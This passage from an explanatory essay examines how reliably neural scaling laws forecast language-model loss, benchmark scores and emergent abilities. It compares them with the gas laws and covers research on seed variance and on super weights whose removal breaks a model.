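Developers use the formula mainly to divide a fixed amount of compute between weights and tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the compute C is about 6ND. With C fixed, the loss is lowest where aA/Nᵃ = bB/Dᵇ, so the best N grows as C to the power b/(a + b). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that a and b are nearly equal in practice, so the best ratio of tokens to weights hardly changes with C.

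This contradicted the earlier work of Kaplan and colleagues. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, and beat it on a wide range of tasks. With the constants above, the formula also predicts a higher loss for Gopher, 2.000.

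### How far the constants move

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 usable data points from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each dot, and then repeated the fit. Their constants differ from the original ones by much more than chance would explain.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
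| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss with 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| Loss with 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Loss with 1 trillion weights, 20 trillion tokens | 1.795 | 1.878 |

The last three rows follow from the constants. For a model in the middle of the original data, the two fits agree to within 0.001, although one value of B is five times the other. The larger B comes with a larger exponent b, and the two differences nearly cancel over the range of the data. At Chinchilla's size they no longer cancel, and the predictions differ by 0.053. According to the refitted formula, lowering Chinchilla's loss by that much would take about ten times its compute. For a model with a trillion weights, the original constants predict a loss below the refitted E, which is the new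 fit's lower limit on the loss of any model.

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors when it should have summed them, a mistake they confirmed. Their paper also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical data set. Stopping early also made their margins of error far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have needed about 600,000 training runs. The original constants imply that developers should use about 70 tokens per weight, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues had reached that ratio by two other methods that did not depend on the faulty fit.

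The refit is also uncertain. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half the estimate. Two fits can therefore match existing training runs equally well and still predict different losses for the next run.

### Forecasts made in advance

The strongest test of a scaling law is a forecast made before the result is known. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained by the same methods as GPT-4 but with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on an internal collection of code that was not in the training data. OpenAI reports "high accuracy", and its graph shows the result on the curve, but it gives no figure for the error. It also withheld the model's size, training data and training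 method, so outsiders could not repeat the forecast.

Marin, an open research project, publicly registered a more recent forecast in advance. Its page for one of its models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, reports that the team predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights and 600 billion training tokens. The prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss, and the runs used to make it took 300 times less compute than the run they predicted.

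An error of 0.2% is hard to judge on its own, because most of the loss is E. Marin used different data from Hoffmann and colleagues, but the refitted Chinchilla constants give a rough sense of scale. With those constants, the predicted loss is about 2.04 for such a model and about 2.42 with 300 times less compute. A prediction of no improvement would therefore have been off by 19%. Marin's error would be about 1% of the improvement the team had to predict, which is impressive.

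The same project then tried a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Liang (2026), *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them active at a time. The run finished with a lower loss, which pleased the developers but was still a forecasting error.

In each of these successful forecasts, the developers had designed a recipe for scaling up and followed it from the smallest model to the largest. OpenAI presents its forecast as a check on this engineering, and a large miss would have suggested a fault in the run. The forecasts therefore show that loss is predictable within a family of carefully matched models. They are weaker evidence about a model with a new architecture or a different mixture of data.

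The standard formula's forecasts can also be badly wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test on Hoffmann and colleagues' own data. The formula matched all the runs well when the largest were included in the fit. When it was fitted only to the small runs, it predicted poorly for test runs that used up to 50 times more compute than the largest of the small runs, and its predictions became worse as this gap grew.

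Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, explain how this can happen. They fitted the formula to four published sets of runs by the usual method, which starts a search from many guesses and keeps the best result. They then looked for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and chose those with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs.

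Some of this spread arose because the usual search missed the best fit, leaving a fitting error 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better searching does not always remove the ambiguity. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best possible that differed by a factor of 75 in compute. They propose an algorithm that rules out whole regions of possible constants and returns guaranteed limits on the predictions of all nearly best fits. These limits would be more useful in a safety case than a single curve, but they hold only if the formula is right.

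The formula for average loss is also in doubt. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one in which the effects of model size and data interact, whereas the Chinchilla formula adds them. On one large collection of runs, both formulas explain more than 99% of the variation in loss. Skaling's typical error is about half that of the Chinchilla formula inside the range of the fit, but only 6% smaller far outside it. A close fit to past runs is therefore weak evidence about which formula to trust for much larger ones.

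Because many curves fit the data, one accurate forecast is limited evidence that the next will be accurate, particularly if the next model is much larger again. Marin's success still counts, since a forecaster can choose a good curve from among those that fit.

### Whole training curves on one shape

Scaling laws usually concern only the loss at the end of training. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found a regularity in the whole loss curve. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million weights to predict either the next move in chess or the next piece of a small image, training each model for the length of time best for its size. They then subtracted the estimated floor E from every loss curve, divided what remained by its final value, and measured time as a fraction of the full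 run. The curves for all the sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another.

Physicists call this a scaling collapse, and they see it in magnets and other materials when they rescale measurements from samples of different sizes. For networks it follows from the Chinchilla formula. At the best division of compute, the data term is always a/b times the size term. After a fraction x of the run, the data term is larger by a factor of x⁻ᵇ, so the rescaled loss is

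(1 + (a/b) x⁻ᵇ) / (1 + a/b).

With the refitted constants, any model, whatever its size, should have a reducible loss (the part above E) about 14% higher halfway through its training run than at the end.

This calculation applies to training with a constant learning rate. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards zero during a run, which gives the curves more complicated shapes. Qiu and colleagues found that these curves still collapse, and more tightly than those from constant-rate training. For up to the last half of training, the rescaled curves of different models differed less than one model's unrescaled curves differ between seeds. A model of random noise in the training steps explains most of this. Runs with different seeds drift apart, but a run whose loss is raised by noise late in training also tends to have a high final loss, so dividing by the final loss removes much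 of the noise.

The same step limits what the collapse can predict, because a run's final loss is unknown until the run ends and can't be obtained from the shape of the curve alone. The collapse is more useful for finding mistakes. When Qiu and colleagues used one learning rate for every width, instead of the muP rules, the curves separated even for small models whose final losses were almost the same. The curves also separated when the amount of data grew too fast with model size. The experiments are small, and none used ordinary text, but they are some of the best evidence that networks approach a well-defined limit when size and training time grow together. The older infinite-width theories keep training time fixed.

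### Where the exponents come from

A fitted curve is more trustworthy if someone can derive it. Several explanations produce power laws, and they disagree about what causes them.

Bahri's *Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* distinguishes two regimes and derives both in exactly solvable networks. The variance-limited regime concerns random departures from the limit of infinite data or width. A network trained on D examples differs from one trained on unlimited data by an amount of order 1/√D. These differences are positive as often as negative, so they add an amount of order 1/D to the average squared error. The same argument applies to width. It predicts an exponent of 1 regardless of the data, so it cannot explain the exponents for language models, which are closer to 1/3.

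In the resolution-limited regime, the network has to fill in the gaps between its examples. If D examples are spread over a space of d dimensions, neighbouring ones are about D^(−1/d) apart. A network that draws straight lines between them makes errors proportional to the square of that distance, which makes a squared-error loss proportional to D^(−4/d). The exponent now depends on the dimension of the data, and an exponent of 0.366 would correspond to about 11 dimensions. But English text has no agreed dimension, so for language this is more an interpretation of the exponent than a test of the theory.

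Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn separate skills, starting with those needed most often. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). A network with room for only the n most common skills fails on the rest, whose combined frequency is proportional to n⁻ᵃ. If n grows in proportion to the number of weights, this gives the size term of the scaling law. The network also needs a minimum number of examples to learn each skill, which leads to a data exponent of a/(1 + a). Theorists have since proved versions of this picture for several simplified networks.

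The simplest version of the skills theory predicts Chinchilla's data exponent from its size exponent. When Besiroglu and colleagues corrected Chinchilla's fit, they found a size exponent of 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.258. Their fitted data exponent was 0.366, more than five standard errors away. The original, uncorrected constants agree better with the theory, with a prediction of 0.253 against a fitted 0.285. More elaborate versions may do better, but confidence in any of them is limited by how reliably the exponents have been measured.

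Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) look for the cause in the network instead of the data. A layer of width m has only m independent directions for representing features of the text, and language has many more features than that. The network therefore stores them in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/m, so interference between features adds a loss of about 1/m. If developers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of weights grows as m³ and the size exponent should be 1/3, which is within one standard error of the refitted 0.348. But if depth stays fixed, the number of weights grows only as m² and the exponent should be 1/2, so the agreement depends on how depth grows with width.

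*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct derivation from data. It begins with how far back a network can make use of the text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about 1/√P, so the greatest useful distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). For example, if doubling the distance halves the correlation, the network needs four times as much data to use text twice as far back.

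Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict, but with diminishing returns. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^−γ. Combining the two relations gives a reducible loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). This result assumes that the network learns short-range patterns quickly, so that its loss is limited by how far back it can use context. This assumption would fail for shallow networks and for the fixed kernels of infinite-width theory.

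They tested the formula on small transformers trained from scratch on either simple children's stories or Wikipedia articles. They found γ to be 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. In both cases, the predicted slope closely matched that of the measured loss curves, especially for models that could take in long stretches of text. The loss curves for different context lengths also collapsed onto one after rescaling, as the theory predicts.

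Unlike the other explanations, the formula has no adjustable constants. But it is not fully independent of the networks, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. They did this because nobody can count every long sequence of words, and they defend it by showing that three kinds of transformer gave consistent values. The theory covers only the case where data is the limiting factor, and the tests used far less text than developers use for their largest models.

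A derivation of this kind moves the question from networks to language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) gives a longer one, which starts from the power law for word frequencies, derives the growth of vocabulary in longer texts, and ends with the scaling of loss, stating its assumptions at each step. It leaves open why the entropy of language should follow a power law. Cagnetta and colleagues also mention work by Maissam Barkeshli and others in which networks trained on random walks show power-law scaling, although the data contain no obvious power law. Since so many mechanisms lead to similar curves, a straight line on a logarithmic graph is weak evidence for any one of them.

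### Comparison with the gas law

The ideal gas law is pV = NkT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules and T the temperature. Its form follows from mechanics. A molecule of mass m that moves at speed v between two walls a distance ℓ apart hits one of them every 2ℓ/v seconds and transfers momentum 2mv each time, so it exerts an average force of mv²/ℓ on that wall. Adding up all the molecules gives pV = N times the average of mv², and at equilibrium that average is kT. The constant k is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin for any gas that is thin enough, so an engineer can switch from helium to nitrogen without fitting the law again.

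The constants in a scaling law depend on the training data, the type of model and the training settings. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that Hoffmann and colleagues' results put the best model size for Gopher's training compute at 40 billion weights on one collection of web text and 73 billion on another, although part of the difference comes from a change of method. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that fill in many missing tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Their size should grow with compute at about the same rate as that of ordinary models, but they need 2.2 to 6.7 times more data at a given compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that Kaplan and colleagues recommended too little data partly because Kaplan's group used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs do worse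 than they could have.

These changes are somewhat regular. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* describes a way to translate a scaling law from one training set to another and tests it on six collections of text. Combining the results from several collections gave better predictions for a new one than a separate fit did. The method still requires training models on the new data first.

Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with both Boyle's law and Kepler's laws. Kepler's are the better comparison, because he found them in tables of planetary positions and they made good predictions for decades before Newton derived them. But Kepler's laws apply to any planet, while scaling laws have to be fitted separately for each family of models.

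Errors in loss forecasts also behave differently from fluctuations in a gas, which become relatively smaller as the gas gets larger. The main forecast error comes from uncertain constants and perhaps a wrong formula, and it grows with the gap in size between the small models and the large one. Scaling laws also have no equivalent of a rate function, which would give the probability of a large error.

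The average loss also describes some kinds of text better than others. The molecules of a pure gas are alike, so the pressure on one wall is a good guide to the pressure on another. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 transformers to study how the gaps in loss between different kinds of test text change with scale. They point out that the clean trends in total loss come from averaging over these different kinds of text, which hides differences in how well a model does on each.

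## Does a predictable loss make scores and abilities predictable?

People who decide whether to release a model need to know what it can do. Average loss does not directly measure ability in a subject such as algebra or computer security, because most of the text used to compute it has nothing to do with that subject. Developers therefore also test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A scaling law for loss can forecast a benchmark score only if the score varies with the loss in a regular way.

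### From a probability to a score

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a model's probabilities become a score on multiple-choice questions, using five families of openly available models and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability p that the model gives to the right option, and the model's loss on that question is −ln p. The tester then divides p by the total probability of the listed options, ignoring anything else the model might have written. The model scores 1 if the right option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

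After each step, Schaeffer and colleagues computed the rank correlation between training compute and the result for each question, across the models of a family. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always gave a better result. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the measure was ln p. The figure is the same for p, which ranks the models in the same order. Dividing p by the total probability of the listed options lowered the figure to about 40%, and marking answers right or wrong lowered it further.

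The division makes scores harder to predict because it makes them depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose the right one of four options has a share of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrongly if one has 0.5 and the other two have 0.05 each. A scaling law for the right answer cannot distinguish these cases. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability of the wrong options usually rises with compute too, but that it varied by several orders of magnitude for any given p.

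Part of the final drop arises because answers are marked only right or wrong. Suppose the smaller models in a family all get a question wrong and the larger ones all get it right. No larger model does worse than a smaller one, yet the rank correlation is at most 0.87, and it is only 0.52 if just the largest tenth of the models succeed. Coarse marking can't explain the earlier drop, because the shares vary continuously.

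Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that these shifts between wrong options don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because a score depends on which option has the highest probability, not on a sum of probabilities. The average of ln p alone therefore doesn't determine the score. If the shifts were independent from question to question, the score over thousands of questions would still hardly fluctuate, but forecasters would have to measure its trend separately.

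### How often is the trend regular?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often scores follow loss in a simple way. They re-examined 46 tasks for which Samir Gadre and colleagues had published results, and looked for a form that earlier researchers had proposed:

score = a exp(cL) + b

Here L is the loss on a separate sample of text, and a, b and c are constants for the task. Eighteen of the tasks (39%) followed the formula closely. As loss improved, scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

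Small choices in the set-up could change the trend. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, a collection of web text, models trained on another collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a question-answering benchmark, than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed. They also compared two projects that had both trained models on C4 and tested them on CommonsenseQA. The scores followed a clean trend in one project and changed direction in the other, which had offered fewer answer choices.

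The 39% comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it is not the probability that a new task will scale smoothly. Some of the irregular trends may also come from too narrow a range of models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because its models had similar losses, but it did show one in the other project, where losses varied more. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may remove some of the difficulties they found.

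More careful tuning is one such method. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million weights. They tried different combinations of training settings at each size and kept the best. They could not find a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations, but found an accurate one with 256. Small models are very sensitive to their settings, so uneven tuning can hide a real trend in loss, and this problem also affects scores.

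The same paper relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal loss, even when their sizes and architectures differ. Loss would then determine a model's scores much as temperature and density determine the pressure of a gas. But one could know that two models will get the same score without knowing what that score will be.

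Loss predicts scores only while the data stays the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families, which differed in their training. The models' losses on ordinary web text poorly predicted how they ranked on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, with a rank correlation of only 0.36.

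### Forecasts that came close

Several groups have forecast scores successfully in spite of these problems. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out loss altogether and fit scores directly to compute:

−ln Q = A/Cᵅ

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −ln Q. A family of models that starts at 1% will then reach 10%, 32%, 56% and 75% with successive tenfold increases in compute. The same law holds throughout, although someone who saw only the first few models might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

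Krajewski and colleagues fitted this law to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, methods that first predicted the log-probability of the right answers and then converted it to a score had errors about three times as large as those of the direct method. Errors from the first stage carried over into the second.

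The forecasts depend on a fixed mixture of training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, the models scored no better than chance in mathematics and programming. The researchers also excluded scores less than five points above guessing from their fits, because those scores were too noisy. The method therefore can't predict when an ability will first appear if none of the small models has it, which is the forecast a safety team would most want.

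Success rates are harder than loss to forecast from models with far less compute than the target. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar law on 128 GSM8K problems, which require models to write out their answers. They used the models in one family that took less compute to predict the one that took the most. The prediction was reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Even then, the error was about 10% of the logarithm of the success rate, so a forecast of 20% would be compatible with an actual rate between 17% and 24%. By comparison, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss using models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

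Forecasts improve when the measurement is closer to the task. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a forecast for CORE, a combined score on 22 tasks. The forecast takes the model's loss on the correct answers for 17 of the tasks, converts each task's loss to a score and averages the scores. For a model left out of the fit, the predicted score was 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865, with a margin of error of 0.0015.

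Patel and colleagues instead had each model read worked solutions written by stronger models. They recorded, for example, how often the solution's next token was among the model's top few guesses. A combination of such measures raised the rank correlation with benchmark scores from 0.36 to 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the combination. Such measures also roughly halved forecast error across an 18-fold range of compute. They can improve before the score does because a model that can't yet finish a problem may still recognise many of the steps.

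### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The best-known argument against forecasting is that some abilities appear without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³.

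Experts can misread a flat curve too. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3, later passed the test with no major change to either.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps are a "mirage" produced by the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the score rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. A smoother measure, such as the loss on each token, would show steady progress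 from the start.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that loss on the right answers was already improving while scores were flat. But they pointed out that scores also jump on tests where the model only has to pick a category, so strict marking of long answers can't be the whole explanation. They also couldn't tell from the improving loss when the score would rise. The 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, leaves some exceptions too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with the sharpest jumps still had sharp jumps under smoother measures.

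A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if it can be forecast precisely enough. In the 20-token example, if p is forecast to be between 0.94 and 0.96, the score could be anywhere from 29% to 44%, and longer tasks magnify the uncertainty further. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) reports fitting the curves of emergent tasks only after the fact, and describes predicting them as a long way off.

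Zhao and colleagues found another reason for sudden jumps in small networks. In one experiment, they trained 200 transformers of each size, differing only in their random seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of networks that could do the longer sums fairly well and one of networks that mostly failed. As network size increased, the share in the successful cluster rose gradually, and so did the average score. The most common score jumped when the successful cluster became the larger one.

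Researchers usually train one model of each size, so whether they see a smooth curve or a jump is partly luck. Zhao and colleagues showed this on a related counting task by following single seeds across sizes. One seed gave a nearly straight line and another a sudden jump. The same seed gives unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws. Averaging over many seeds would hide the clusters. If half the networks score 90% and half score 5%, the average is 47.5%, which no network scored.

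The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the score with the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously with the network's probabilities, so strict marking does not explain them. They also found clusters in a language model with 500 million weights. They reset part of its top layers at random 80 times, each time training it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 models scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times as large scored about 25% or better in every run.

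Across those 80 runs, the distribution of training losses had a single smooth peak. Loss was nearly self-averaging, but the ability to answer a multiple-choice question depended on the seed. These experiments used small networks or partial retraining, so it is unknown how many abilities of the largest models also depend on the seed.

### Where the gas law fails

Gases can also change abruptly. Steam at atmospheric pressure obeys the ideal gas law fairly well as it cools, until it condenses at 100 °C and shrinks to about 1/1,600 of its volume. Wei and colleagues call emergence a phase transition by analogy with such changes.

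The difference is that physicists can often calculate where the gas law will fail. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals added two constants to it, a for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they take up:

(p + a/v²)(v − b) = kT

Here p is the pressure, v is the volume per molecule and T is the temperature. The equation implies that above a critical temperature of 8a/(27kb), no amount of pressure will turn the gas into a liquid. Below that temperature, enough pressure will liquefy the gas, and the ideal gas law then fails completely. Van der Waals estimated a and b for carbon dioxide from its small departures from the ideal gas law, and calculated a critical temperature of 32.5 °C. Thomas Andrews had measured 30.9 °C.

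Nobody has an equation like this for language models. Researchers find the threshold for an ability by training models above and below it, and the threshold can move when the data or the method changes. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which training on written instructions hurt performance on new tasks for models with 8 billion weights or fewer and improved it only for much larger models. Another team soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different architecture.

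The two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found have a counterpart in physics. Vapour cooled slightly below its boiling point may condense in one flask and remain vapour in the next. At equilibrium, the range of temperatures in which both outcomes are likely narrows as the number of molecules grows, so the transition in a large volume of gas is sharp and repeatable. Similarly, larger networks in the addition experiment eventually succeeded with most seeds. But a larger language model is also close to being able to learn harder things, so at any size it may acquire some abilities only with some seeds.

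### Broad averages and single questions

Average scores over many tasks follow smoother trends than scores on single tasks. Gadre and colleagues, who got the 39% figure from 46 tasks, found clearer trends when they combined results from dozens of benchmarks. If each of 46 scores missed its trend by 5 points, independently of the others, their average would miss by only about 0.7 points. Errors shared by all the tasks would not cancel, as with the correlated coins.

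Some organisations, such as the research group Epoch AI, publish still broader measures. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using a method related to item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who took different tests. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so it can place models on one scale even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) mentions a narrower use of item response theory, reconstructing a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small selection of its questions.

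METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in the collection, the crossing point lies beyond the data and the estimate becomes unreliable.

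A time horizon is also a poor guide to which tasks a model can be trusted with. Suppose the fitted curve is logistic, a standard S-shape, and a model succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 48-minute tasks. The same curve gives 99% success only for tasks that take a little over a minute, and 99.9% for tasks that take about five seconds. These last figures depend almost entirely on the assumed shape, because a few hundred tasks are too few to measure a failure rate of one in a thousand.

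Performance on individual questions often lacks the regularity of the averages. Krajewski and colleagues recall that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of its compute, but noted that success on individual problems could fall as models grew. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) describes running small models 100 times on each question. Success rates rose with model size on most questions, but the patterns varied too much for a single curve to describe them all. The method therefore groups questions with similar patterns before extrapolating.

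People also cannot reliably tell from how hard a question seems whether a model will answer it correctly. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger and more heavily trained models still made mistakes on questions that people find easy, so users could not identify a level of difficulty below which the models were reliable. PredictaBoard, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a second program, called an assessor, can do better. The assessor estimates the chance that the model will answer each question correctly, and if the estimate is too low, the question does not go to the model. PredictaBoard measures how many questions the pair can accept while keeping the error rate on them below a chosen limit. A model with a lower average score can do better on this test if its mistakes are easier to predict.

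## Can one weight, one seed or a few documents change the whole network?

Whether a model answers a particular question correctly can depend on details that its average score doesn't reflect. By contrast, removing one molecule from a litre of gas would lower its pressure by only about 4 parts in 10²³. Researchers have tested how sensitive networks are by changing one small thing at a time: a weight, the seed, a few training documents, or the subject of a short round of further training.

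### Removing a single weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting one weight to zero can destroy a language model's ability to write text. They call such a weight a super weight. Without it, perplexity (e raised to the average loss) rose about a thousandfold, and scores on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Meta's Llama-7B has one super weight among its 7 billion weights, and the other models they list have between one and six. Apple, where the researchers worked, reports that removing thousands of other unusually large weights did little harm, even when those weights were larger than the super weight.

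A super weight has this power because it sits in an early layer, where it helps turn a large input into an activation (a number passed between layers) far larger than the rest. Connections that skip over the later layers carry this activation through the network almost unchanged, whatever the prompt. The super weight also lowers the probability of very common words such as "the", which would otherwise crowd out words that carry meaning.

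Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models with the weights Yu and colleagues had listed, and perplexity rose enormously in all five. They also zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, saw no effect, and concluded that super weights are not universal. This is weak evidence, because a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. One of the unaffected models, Llama-3.1-8B, is also a close relative of Llama-3-8B, which collapsed when they removed its three listed weights.

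Better evidence that some models lack super weights comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few groups of weights, called experts. In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) searched several of these models for super weights, using an adapted version of Yu and colleagues' method. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently when he removed the candidate weights. He suspects that most such models have no super weights because their training spreads computation evenly among experts, but he did not test this.

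Models of this kind can still depend on very few experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. The table shows the result alongside three from Subramanian and colleagues. The first three scores are for school science questions, on which guessing gives 25%, and the last is for mathematics problems.

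| Model | Parts removed | Perplexity | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 of 1.28 billion weights | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 of 7 billion weights | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 7 billion weights | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 experts | 3.3 → 5.2 | 97.6% → 4.0% |

When Su and colleagues instead removed experts from DeepSeek-R1 at random, the model still scored 98%. A developer would notice the first three failures immediately because perplexity rises so far. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity of 5.2 is much less alarming. A smaller DeepSeek model has a perplexity of 6.3 when intact, yet it solves 38% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. A developer who checked only average loss on ordinary text would have had little warning that the damaged model had lost almost all its ability in mathematics.

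### Why most weights matter so little

Other evidence suggests that networks are very robust. Subramanian and colleagues cite work in which researchers could delete 30% to 50% of a language model's weights without retraining it. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports that two careful methods of deleting weights kept perplexity close to the original for most models, but Falcon 7B's perplexity rose from 19.9 to 85.7 under one method.

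The shape of the loss around a trained network helps to explain this. Near a minimum, a small change in the weights raises the loss by about

ΔL ≈ ½ Σᵢ hᵢ δᵢ²

where δᵢ is the size of the change along direction i and hᵢ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Huang and Deng report that measured curvatures consist of a few large values and a great mass of values near zero. Suppose a network with a billion weights had a curvature of 100 in 100 directions and zero in all the others. A random change would fall almost entirely in the flat directions. On average it would raise the loss ten million times less than a change of the same size along one of the sharp directions.

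Training does not treat every weight alike, so its success shows only that networks tolerate typical disturbances to their weights. Some defenders of the comparison with gases draw the broader conclusion that networks can't be very sensitive to their weights, because training moves all of them and would otherwise fail. When Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B with a standard method, which adjusts whole layers in a coordinated way, the super weights changed in size by only 0.03% on average. When they trained only super weights, using between 100 and 8,192 of them, accuracy fell to chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although they ran this comparison with only one seed.

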